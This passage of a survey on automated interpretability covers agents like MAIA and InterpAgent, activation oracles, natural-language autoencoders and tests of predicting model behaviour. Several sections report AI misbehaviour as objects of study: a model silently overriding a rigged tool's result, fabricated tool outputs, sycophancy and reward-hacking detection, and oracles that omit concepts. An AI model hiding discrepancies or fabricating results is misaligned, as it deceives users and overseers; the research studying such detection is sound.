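Fuzzing, the score that agreed best with people in the earlier study, was unreliable here under every kind of change. The two studies used different models and texts, so it is unclear how far either result generalises. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation on several random draws and distrusting the results if the ICC is below 0.5 or if the top features overlap less than twice as much as expected by chance. Repeating the evaluation can reveal random errors, but not mistakes that the scoring model makes every time.

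### An agent for image models

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes MAIA, an agent built at MIT that uses GPT-4V, a model that reads both text and images, to study image models. MAIA writes short programs that find the 15 images in a dataset that most activate a neuron, generate new images, or edit existing ones. It can therefore test how a neuron responds when an image changes slightly, which a model that labels a fixed set of examples can't do. If a neuron seems to respond to bow ties, MAIA can replace a bow tie with a plain shirt and check whether the activation falls. It then revises its hypothesis and designs another test.

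The researchers tested MAIA on 300 neurons from three image models. Its labels predicted activations on new images better than labels from MILAN, an older system that labels each neuron from a fixed set of images, and often about as well as labels from human experts who used the same tools. The correct labels for real neurons aren't known, so the researchers also built 85 artificial neurons from a program that detects objects named in text. Human judges saw the correct label alongside two competing labels, and preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons and to an expert's in 53%.

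This doesn't quite show that MAIA matched the experts. They beat MILAN more often than MAIA did (83% of the time), though they labelled only a quarter of the neurons. The artificial neurons were also designed to be easy to name, since each responded to one simple concept, to either of two, or to one only when another was present. Success on them is weak evidence that MAIA can label neurons whose concept has no ordinary name.

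A more practical test used a dog-breed classifier trained on images in which each breed usually appeared against a particular background. The researchers changed these pairings in the test images. MAIA examined 50 neurons and kept 22 that it judged to respond to the dog rather than the background. A new classifier using only those 22 was right on 83.7% of the test images, compared with 73.1% for the original model and 70.5% for classifiers using 22 random neurons. When researchers chose 22 neurons using images without the misleading pairings, accuracy reached 86.5%. On this one artificial dataset, MAIA's findings helped improve accuracy on images unlike the training data, without anyone supplying examples of such images.

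MAIA still needed people to catch its mistakes, including confirmation bias and conclusions drawn from too few images. To reduce the bias, it could have a new instance of GPT-4V describe the results without seeing the earlier experiments. The researchers did not test how much this helped. MAIA's tools also failed at times. For example, if the image editor fails to remove a bow tie, the activation stays high, and MAIA may wrongly conclude that bow ties don't matter.

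*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a later version of the design that can write experiments more freely and reuse earlier results. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to label visual concepts and makes it conclude after 25 rounds.

### Agents for language models

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a similar system called InterpAgent. It takes a label for a feature and writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It runs the prompts through the model, scores the label on seven measures, looks at where the label did worst, and revises it up to four times. If two quite different labels do equally well, it reports both.

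One feature in a Gemma 2 model was first labelled as being about knowledge and understanding of technology, but InterpAgent found that it responded to informal French. Prompts written from the old label activated the feature no more than control prompts did. Prompts written from the best new label activated it more than the controls did, by 2.5 standard deviations. But for another revision with almost the same wording, the controls activated the feature more, by 0.7 standard deviations. With so few prompts, a label can pass or fail depending on which ones the agent writes.

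Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label ranked above the original for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini ran the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. These figures are weak evidence that revision improves labels, because each original competed against up to four revisions. With four revisions, a random ranking would put one of them first 80% of the time. Gemini and Claude did about as well as chance, and Claude's figure rests on only 60 features. GPT-4o mini did worse, with the original label ranking first far more often than chance would predict. A fairer test would compare the original with only the final revision, on prompts that were not used to produce either label.

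The system can also search for features when nobody knows where to look, by comparing activations on different groups of prompts and picking out the features that best tell the groups apart. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando tried this on one of OpenAI's weight-sparse models, where researchers had already identified four important neurons by hand. The search found two of them in under two minutes, while the manual analysis had taken about a day. It missed a neuron that responds to both single and double quotation marks, because that neuron doesn't distinguish the groups. The researchers had chosen prompt groups for each kind of quotation mark, which made the search considerably easier.

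Revising a feature's label took 13 model calls and about three minutes. With GPT-4o mini this cost $0.0061, compared with $0.0002 for a label written in one step. At the GPT-4o mini price, revising the labels of all 30 million features in Anthropic's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku would cost about $180,000. The most expensive model that Marin-Llobet and Ferrando considered, at $0.124 per feature, would raise the total to about $3.7 million, which a large AI developer could still afford.

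In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain what each component of a known circuit does. The agent proposes three to five hypotheses at a time and chooses its own prompts. It can read a component's attention weights, or replace the component's output with its output on another prompt and see how the model's answer changes. It made an average of 14.2 such tool calls per component.

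The researchers tested the agent on six circuits that people had already explained, and GPT-5 judged whether the explanations matched. The agent often agreed with the experts, though rarely on everything. But Claude did about as well when it read a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one step. Haklay and colleagues argue that comparing final answers does not measure the agent's better research process, such as testing its hypotheses on new kinds of prompts. That is a fair criticism of the measure, but better experiments should lead to better answers on some tasks, and the results on these six did not show that.

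### Memory and shared blind spots

Some of the agent's apparent success may have come from memory or guessing rather than experiments. One of the six circuits completes sentences in which one person gives something to another, like the example of Juana and Kristi above. When the researchers asked Claude about this circuit without giving it any results, it recalled specific components and their published roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit. Claude's recall was easy to miss because Claude never mentioned recognising the task during its analysis, and its answers contained mistakes and mostly used different terms from the original paper. On another task, Claude did not seem to remember the published work but could guess something close to the published answer.

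To find out whether Claude was using the evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed the real results with scrambled ones:

result = (1 − α) · original + α · scrambled

Scrambling the results sharply reduced Claude's accuracy once α rose above 0.7. It should have made little difference if Claude were only reciting the published answer, so memory alone can't explain its performance. At lower values of α, accuracy hardly changed, either because Claude could still detect the pattern despite the noise or because it was filling gaps from memory.

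Published answers can also be wrong. Experts had described one component in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token got the most attention only 42% of the time. Grading against the experts' description would favour an agent that recites the literature over one that reports what it observes.

The researchers therefore proposed a test that doesn't require a published answer. If two components perform the same function, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. They scored each grouping of components from −1 to 1 by how much more interchangeable the components were within groups than between them. On the circuit Claude recalled, the experts' groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. On four of five tasks, groupings with higher scores tended to match the experts' more closely, which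 is some evidence that the test works. However, the test checks only how components are grouped, so two interchangeable components could share the same wrong label without lowering the score.

Errors that the models share are harder to detect than reliance on memory. The model that writes labels, the model that scores them and the model under study have usually learned from similar text. A feature may represent something that people have no word for, a possibility OpenAI raised in 2023. The first model may then give it the nearest familiar name, and the second may accept it. There is little direct evidence of such shared errors, and two models remembering the same paper is only a mild example. Still, the possibility weakens any test that relies mainly on one language model's opinion to check another's. Measured activations and interventions are better checks because the results come from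 the model under study, although an AI system still chooses which inputs to try.

### Labels that nobody checks

Even rare labelling errors can also cause problems when someone searches a large set of labels. Suppose a dictionary has a million features, 20 of them related to deception, and the labelling model wrongly writes "deception" for one feature in 10,000. A search for that word would return about 100 wrong features, along with any of the 20 that are labelled correctly. A researcher could test all of these in a few days and discard the mistakes. But if the model has labelled one of the 20 "dialogue in crime fiction", the search will miss it, and the researcher will have no reason to test it.

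Automatic filters can reduce the number of false leads, but not the number of missed features. When InterpAgent searched for features specific to five language families, its statistical tests returned 8,353 candidates, and an AI judge kept 69. These 69 features were significantly more active on text in the right languages than on random text. This result supports the judge's selections, but it doesn't show how many good features were among the 8,284 candidates it rejected.

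People can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample of labels. If they check 300 and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the labels are wrong, which could still mean up to about 10,000 wrong labels in a million. The sample would also have to include features that score badly or rarely activate, since an automatic system is most likely to mislabel these. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in one large Gemma 2 dictionary never activated in 10 million tokens of text, so the labelling model had no examples to read for them.

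## Models trained to put activations into words

The systems described so far label one neuron or feature at a time, so someone still has to work out what all the features active on a token mean together. Several research groups have instead trained language models to take in a whole activation and describe it, or answer questions about it, in ordinary English. Anyone can read the output, but the model can write a fluent answer whether or not the activation supports it.

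### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study that researchers fine-tune to answer questions about activations. In the version that Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) describe in *Activation Oracles*, the oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer, a placeholder token for each activation, and a question. After the oracle's second layer, a program adds each activation to the vector at its placeholder:

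h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own vector and v is the activation from the model under study. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so the oracle can handle activations from any layer but receives only the direction of v.

The training set has about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the model under study has instructions to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about that behaviour. In others, the oracle answers yes/no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the rest, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. These examples can be made from any text because they need no labels. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter one, much less than the dictionaries described earlier required.

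An oracle could do well on these tasks by recovering the model's input text and answering from that, which is called text inversion. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested oracles on information that was not in the text. They fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, gave them only "My name is" and a name, and asked the oracle for facts such as the person's favourite food. The oracle had never seen activations from a fine-tuned model. It was right about 14% of the time on open models, compared with about 5% for an untrained copy, and 35% of the time on Claude 3.5 Haiku. These scores are low, but the facts may be hard to find in the activations by any method, since linear probes reached only 25% on a similar dataset. Oracles also did better than other interpretability tools at recovering information that researchers had trained models not to reveal.

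### Better oracles

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attributed some of the oracles' vague and invented answers to their training questions. Many questions asked for details of the model's instructions that the activations probably did not contain, so the oracle learned to guess. To create new questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations.

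The new questions raised the oracle's score on a collection of tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. The score reached 0.435 when the researchers also trained on text the model had written itself, used five neighbouring layers and doubled the strength of the injected activations. Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal, and consider it more important that the oracle's answers are more specific and contain less made-up information.

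They also found that earlier tests had understated what oracles could do. On one test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle was right only 50% of the time, because it tended to answer "No" to everything. But when sycophantic and non-sycophantic cases were compared in pairs, it favoured "Yes" over "No" more strongly for the sycophantic case in 83% of them. The strength of its preference therefore did carry information about sycophancy, though judging a single case would require labelled examples to decide how strong a preference should count as a "Yes".

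An oracle's reports also depend on its training. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares two sets of training data. Training on one set gave much better detection of reward hacking (0.950 against 0.808), in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, but worse results on the other four tests. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that may fail to mention particular concepts even when the activation contains them.

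Asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agree catches some made-up answers. When the task was to name a secret word, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues then drew ten answers for each case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. Answers were right in 94.3% of the cases kept, but those were only 19.4% of all cases, so the filter kept roughly two in five of the correct answers.

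### From activation to text and back

Training an oracle mostly requires questions with known answers, and nobody knows everything an activation represents. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that avoids this problem, the natural-language autoencoder (NLA). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It works like this:

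1. The model under study reads some text, and a program records its activation h at one layer, scaled to length 1.
2. A second copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives h in place of one token's vector and writes an explanation z, usually four or five short passages.
3. A third copy, the reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the one where h came from. It reads z, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) turns its final activation into a reconstruction, ĥ.
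4. Training adjusts the verbaliser and the reconstructor to reduce ‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes those with the smallest reconstruction errors more likely.

Untrained verbalisers wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on text from Claude Opus 4.5. They showed Opus a passage and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of it. Opus's answers already sounded like an account of a model's thoughts, before the verbaliser had learned anything from reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that using them introduces unknown biases.

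They measure quality by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the FVU defined earlier. It was 0.3–0.4 after this first stage and 0.6–0.8 at the end. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 GPU-hours. Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens per activation, so covering a 10,000-token transcript would take five million tokens. However, an NLA need not be retrained for every version of a model, since *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports little loss of reconstruction quality on lightly fine-tuned versions.

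Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the work, warns that explanations can be wrong. Some contain details not in the text, such as a phrase about a white jacket in an explanation of a poem about a rabbit. Readers can catch these errors by checking the text, but errors about the model's reasoning are harder to catch. The researchers therefore read explanations for their general themes and try to confirm findings by other methods.

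### Does a good reconstruction mean a true description?

If the reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a text, the text must carry information about the activation, but its sentences may still be false. The two copies could, for instance, develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

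Even then, the meaning may identify the activation without describing it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar system, built independently by Chalnev, whose explanations were enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Ten yes/no facts can single out one item in 1,000, and a few words quoted from the source text could supply them. Chalnev took the result mostly as confirmation that the cycle works, not that the descriptions are good. Linear probes also classified the same activations better than his system.

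Quoting can work well because the reconstructor is made from the model's own layers. If it reads the last sentence the model read, it will probably produce a similar activation. An explanation of under 500 tokens can't copy all of a long text, but NLAs do sometimes quote sentences word for word.

A false claim can also improve the reconstruction. For a text on Korean history, one explanation named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention. Training could reward this kind of error. Suppose an activation is (0.8, 0.6), where the first number represents Korean history and the second represents everything else. If "a text about history" gives the reconstruction (0.5, 0), the squared error is 0.45. If naming the wrong chronicle gives (0.7, 0), the error falls to 0.37. These numbers are invented, but the experiments showed a similar pattern. Deleting true claims from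 explanations damaged the reconstruction most, but deleting false claims on the right subject did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. Both differences were noisy, so the reconstruction error is a poor test of any single claim.

Including a true and important fact may barely improve the reconstruction. If the model's representation of a lie accounted for 1% of the variance, leaving it out would lower the NLA's score by at most 0.01, when the score is already 0.2–0.4 below its maximum.

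Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, give the most direct evidence that reconstruction can improve while explanations become less useful. They trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B and tested them throughout training. All of the scores rose at first. Later, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became less useful for working out when a book was written and less likely to mention a plausible method for a maths problem.

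The same study also gives good evidence that NLAs can do more than repeat the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to infer the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book, or the native language of someone writing in English. The model was usually more accurate when it read explanations of a few activations than when it read the text itself. The verbaliser may have made some of these inferences itself, since a trained language model can go beyond what the activation contains. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better from the text alone.

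*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a related test on models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Explanations named the word at 14–27% of positions. Since the models never wrote the word, the verbaliser can't have copied it, but it might have guessed it from the hints.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a short final training stage in which a language model rewarded true statements about the text and penalised false ones. When they used this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague. The reward covers only claims that someone can check against the text. An NLA trained this way will make fewer visible mistakes, so readers may trust its claims about reasoning more, without any evidence that those claims are more accurate.

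### Three debugging cases

Anthropic's researchers used NLAs to investigate why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in another language to a prompt written entirely in English. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a prompt that mentioned vodka. References to Russian appeared in the explanations before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a reply in a different language, the language of the reply appeared in the explanations well before the model used it, and other foreign languages rarely appeared.

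The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is the strongest of the three cases because the explanations led to a specific guess that the researchers could check outside the model. Retraining without those examples would be a stronger test of whether they caused the behaviour.

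In the second case, the model had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the final answer more than the "ends in 92" features from the tool's output did.

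Some explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. The graph confirms where the number came from, but it doesn't test their conclusion about deception, which matters more for assessing the model's honesty.

In the third case, the model kept giving 48 as the answer to a problem although its written calculations kept producing 24. The researchers already suspected that it had memorised maths problems with wrong answers, and used an NLA to investigate. Starting from a suspicion makes it easier to find support in a long, loosely worded explanation, so a case like this depends even more on outside confirmation. The obvious check is to search the training data for a copy of the problem with 48 as its answer.

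### Training models to explain themselves

Researchers can answer some questions about a model by experiment and use the answers for training. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, did this with two kinds of intervention. In one, they ran a model on "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. In the other, they gave the model a multiple-choice question with a line such as "Hint: B", then removed the hint and recorded the new answer. They trained models to predict these results and tested them on new examples.

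The table gives the share of results that each model predicted exactly when Qwen3-8B was the model under study.

| Model making the prediction | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Li and colleagues take Qwen's lead over Llama as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own computations. At least for the hints, though, the lead may come from Qwen simulating itself rather than observing how it reached the first answer. A copy of Qwen can predict what Qwen will answer without a hint by answering the question itself, while Llama would often get a different answer.

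Similarity also seems to matter in a third task, describing what activates a feature. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features. On the same features, two closely related models scored 77.0 and 77.1, and Qwen scored 70.3. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 after the researchers trained a map between the two models' activations. So a model explains itself better than an unrelated model does, but a closely related model may do just as well. Li and colleagues found that explanations were better when the two models' activations were more alike.

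Fine-tuning a model to explain itself can also change its behaviour, which would make the explanations it was trained on out of date. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem. Suppose the original model answers A with a hint and B without it, so it learns to report that removing the hint would change its answer. By the end of training it may answer B either way, and that report would be false.

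To limit such changes, Guo and colleagues added a second term to the training loss:

loss = explanation error + λ · change in behaviour

The second term measures how far the model's answers have moved from the original model's. Some answers still changed, and where the original explanation no longer fitted, the trained model's explanation usually matched its current behaviour. This happened 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements that depended on whether the user told the story in the first person, and 63% for refusals that depended on the user's stated role. A model that had only learned to imitate its training answers should have kept giving explanations that matched the original model's behaviour, as the model trained without the second term did.

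Guo and colleagues then replaced activations at many layers and tokens. Replacements that changed the model's answer also tended to change its explanation. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.527 for the model trained without the second term. This suggests that the answer and the explanation share much of their computation. Guo and colleagues do not claim that the model is aware of its own thinking.

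These experiments cover one known cue at a time. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls such settings narrow, and trains models to predict the effects of many different edits to ordinary prompts. The models also got better at predicting the effects of hints, though the paper does not claim privileged access. In any of these settings, someone who can run the model can get the true answer by making the edit. Li and colleagues say that in high-stakes uses, people must always check a model's self-explanations with more rigorous methods.

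### Which claims can be checked

Claims about the text are the easiest to check, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used them to learn when an NLA's explanations are false. Claims about broad themes were right more often than claims about names and quotations, and claims that recurred in the explanations of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. However, these patterns may not hold for claims about the model's reasoning.

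If an explanation attributes an answer to a hint, a researcher can test it by removing the hint and running the model again. Testing a claim about an internal step requires changing the activations, which an NLA makes fairly easy. The researcher edits the explanation, has the reconstructor turn the original and edited versions into activations, and adds the difference between them to the model's own activation. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited an explanation to change a planned "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, Claude Opus 4.6 changed its rhyme to match about half the time.

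In the rhyme test, adding a direction made from the word "mouse" might make the model write "mouse" whatever it had planned. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions showed a reward for even ones, and it usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made it give odd numbers more often than adding a random direction did, and the edit contained no odd number for the model to copy. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service. A successful edit also supports only the edited part of an explanation, and the rest may still be invented.

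Claims about what a model believes or intends cannot be tested this directly. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the cases where it made up a result. Some explanations contained phrases such as "mock license records". They knew that the records were false, but they did not know whether Qwen represented them as false or the verbaliser had inferred it. The same problem applies to explanations in which Claude appears to suspect that it is being tested.

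A claim about intention can be tested indirectly if it predicts behaviour on another prompt. If Claude hid the tool's result of 492 because it thought the user could not see it, telling Claude that the user can see it should change the reply, whereas if Claude relied on its earlier answer, the reply should stay the same. Explanations would be most useful for predictions like this, but Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and others in which several tools that read activations, including NLAs, gave no improvement over the transcript alone in predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour.

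## Controlled tests of prediction on new inputs

Someone who can explain a model's output should also be able to predict its output on a somewhat different prompt. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of this, called counterfactual simulatability. An observer sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the model's output on another input. The observer makes no prediction if the explanation gives no basis for one.

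Suppose a model refuses a question about mixing household cleaners and explains that it refuses anything that mentions bleach. An observer can then predict that the model will refuse a question about bleaching a shirt, but can't predict how it will respond to a question about paint. Chen and colleagues score explanations for generality, meaning how well they carry over to other inputs, and for precision, meaning whether the resulting predictions match the model's behaviour. If the model answers the question about bleaching a shirt, its explanation was general but imprecise.

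Even a precise prediction doesn't show that the explanation helped, because the observer might have guessed correctly without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore compares two predictions:

ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′)

ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

P is the observer, x the original input, y the model's answer to it, x′ the new input and e the explanation. The uplift is how much more accurate ŷ₂ is than ŷ₁. The same comparison works for an interpretability tool if e is the tool's output.

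Many of these tests ask the observer for a probability and score it with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve:

AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

Here s⁺ is the observer's score for a randomly chosen case where the right answer is yes, and s⁻ is the score for a randomly chosen case where it is no. If the yes cases get 0.9 and 0.4 and the no cases get 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Only the order counts, so an observer who gives 0.02 to every yes case and 0.01 to every no case scores a perfect 1, despite giving every case a very low chance of being a yes.

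### Predicting whether an answer is right

A model that has learned a sound method for a task should keep getting it right as long as it uses that method. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tests whether activations reveal when Llama-3-8B-Instruct has stopped using such a method.

In one of their five tasks, the model has to say whether an item's price lies between two limits. Earlier research had found that models solve this by checking each limit separately and then combining the results. Huang and colleagues used a linear alignment map, of the kind described earlier, to find the part of the activations that holds such an intermediate step. Their best method, which they call counterfactual simulation, then works as follows:

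1. Run the model on a new prompt and record the part of the activations that holds the step.
2. Insert this part into the model's runs on k familiar prompts.
3. Work out from the algorithm what the answer to each familiar prompt should now be, and count how often the model gives it.

If most of the k answers match, the model probably computed the step properly on the new prompt, and its answer to that prompt is probably right.

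The researchers compared this with the model's confidence in its own answer, and with a probe trained to detect wrong answers from the activations at the last token of the prompt. They then changed details that should not matter, such as the currency of the prices. In the names task (the one with Juana and Kristi), they used names from another language. The table shows the AUROC of each method's best-scoring version for telling right answers from wrong ones.

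| Method | Prices, familiar | Prices, new currency | Names, familiar | Names, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.804 | 0.631 | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Probe | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.822 | 0.607 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.999 | 0.997 |

The probe was the best method on familiar price questions but lost most of its usefulness when the currency changed. A probe can rely on a feature that merely accompanies the real cause. Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten altered settings, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods.

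However, some representations in early layers had a causal role, as the swapping test showed, but still predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them correctly even when its final answer is wrong. The method also did worse when researchers knew less about the algorithm. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects that share little besides their format, it scored 0.785 on familiar prompts, below the 0.810 for confidence.

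This is good evidence that knowing a mechanism can make error detection more robust, but it covers a fairly narrow kind of prediction. The researchers have to run the model on each new prompt first, so they learn whether its answer is likely to be wrong, not what the model would do on a prompt nobody has run. They also didn't compare their method with an observer who simply reads the question and answer, which is enough to check whether 7 lira lies between 5 and 10. The method would be most valuable for questions whose answers are hard to check, but researchers probably haven't worked out the mechanisms for those questions.

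### Predicting which rule a model has learned

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) forecast how models would behave on new inputs without looking at how the models processed those inputs. They trained 270 tiny transformers to classify sequences of brackets. Each training example was either properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A model could therefore classify every training example correctly by checking the nesting or by counting. The two rules give different answers on sequences like "())(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not properly nested.

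All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar sequences, but they differed widely on 1,000 sequences of this new kind. To predict which rule a model would follow, the researchers looked at its attention on familiar sequences only. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets up to position j, and a(j) the attention that the end-of-sequence token pays to that position. An attention head (one of several attention units that work in parallel in a layer) tracks nesting on a sequence if there is a threshold t such that

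a(j) ≥ t exactly when o(j) < c(j)

or exactly when o(j) ≥ c(j). Only a head that separates the positions in one of these ways has information about nesting that a count of the brackets would not need. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80% of the relevant sequences.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new sequences. Only 68% of the models that followed the rule had the head, so its absence was a weaker sign that a model would not follow the rule. In a second experiment, 79 models learned to turn statements into questions, and Li, Kaufmann and colleagues looked for a head that attended to the main verb's auxiliary. The corresponding figures were 76% and 85%. These percentages come from the same models in which they studied the patterns, but they report that attention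 also predicted the behaviour of held-out models. Attention also added information beyond the number of layers and the other training settings.

To test whether these heads carry out the nesting rule, the researchers forced every head to spread its attention evenly over the earlier tokens. Models with one type of hierarchical head then followed the rule less well, as expected. Models with the other type, whose heads switched between the two patterns depending on the last bracket, followed it better, so their attention had been working against the rule, even though it predicted that they would follow it. In the question task, disabling the relevant heads made almost no difference.

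The researchers compare their approach to genetic studies that link red hair to painkiller tolerance. A trait can be a useful sign of something without causing it. This is compatible with Huang and colleagues' finding that causal features were the reliable ones, because the comparisons differ. Huang and colleagues followed one model across different inputs, where the link between an incidental feature and the cause can easily break. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues compared many models that had gone through similar training, and a side effect of learning to nest can distinguish the models that learned it. We should expect the sign to be less reliable for models trained differently.

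Their results also show that an intervention on familiar inputs may reveal little about new ones. Evening out the attention lowered accuracy on familiar sequences by only 0.6% on average, but had large effects on the new sequences. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Another 18 models, all with a single layer, classified the new sequences by the first bracket alone. They could not have done this on familiar sequences without making many mistakes. The researchers suspect that the models formed this circuit early in training and later learned to suppress it on familiar data. If so, the circuit is a real counterpart to the neuron described earlier that stays off in every test.

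This method has obvious problems as a way to audit released models. The researchers knew both candidate rules in advance and could check how hundreds of models behaved on the new inputs, whereas a developer usually has one model and no list of candidate rules. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still calls detecting failures to generalise a significant challenge for interpretability.

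### A contest on olympiad problems

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public competition to test such predictions on much larger reasoning models. Contestants receive a mathematics olympiad problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem, such as new side lengths for a triangle. They have to predict whether the model will still correctly answer most of the altered versions. For each of 180 problems, the organisers are writing a short program that computes the answer from the inputs, so they can generate as many altered versions as they need.

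The plan is to test entries on 30 secret problems and at least eight models, which gives about 240 cases. Because these cases share problems and models, they provide less evidence than 240 independent cases would. The final ranking is due on 1 December 2026. Two simple baselines have been tried on one 8-billion-parameter model. A probe on the activations was right 58% of the time (±7.5 points), and a classifier that used the model's confidence during its reasoning was right 69% (±10 points). Guessing would give 50%, so the probe may have been no better than chance.

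Contestants may use activations, token probabilities and other statistics that don't require access to the model's internals. A high score will therefore support interpretability only if methods that use the internals beat methods that don't.

### Behaviour found in ordinary use

The tests so far concern tasks that researchers picked because there is a right answer or a known rule. *Would this change your answer?*, the 2026 study that Bazzani and Mossing cited, instead covers odd behaviour that turns up when people use a model. In it, Adam Karvonen, an Anthropic fellow, and three researchers at the company describe an automated pipeline called CHIVE, for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It has four steps:

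1. **Sample.** The model under study answers thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the replies and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes/no question that detects the behaviour in a single reply, which stays the same for the rest of the investigation.
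3. **Investigate.** An agent makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each one it collects 30 new replies, and another model counts how many show the behaviour. Some of the edits test rival explanations.
4. **Verify.** A language model reads the whole record and rates from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. For the tests below, the researchers kept investigations with an average of at least 8 over five ratings.

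One investigation concerned a function in an animation script:

randomNum(max, min) = ⌊random × max⌋ + min

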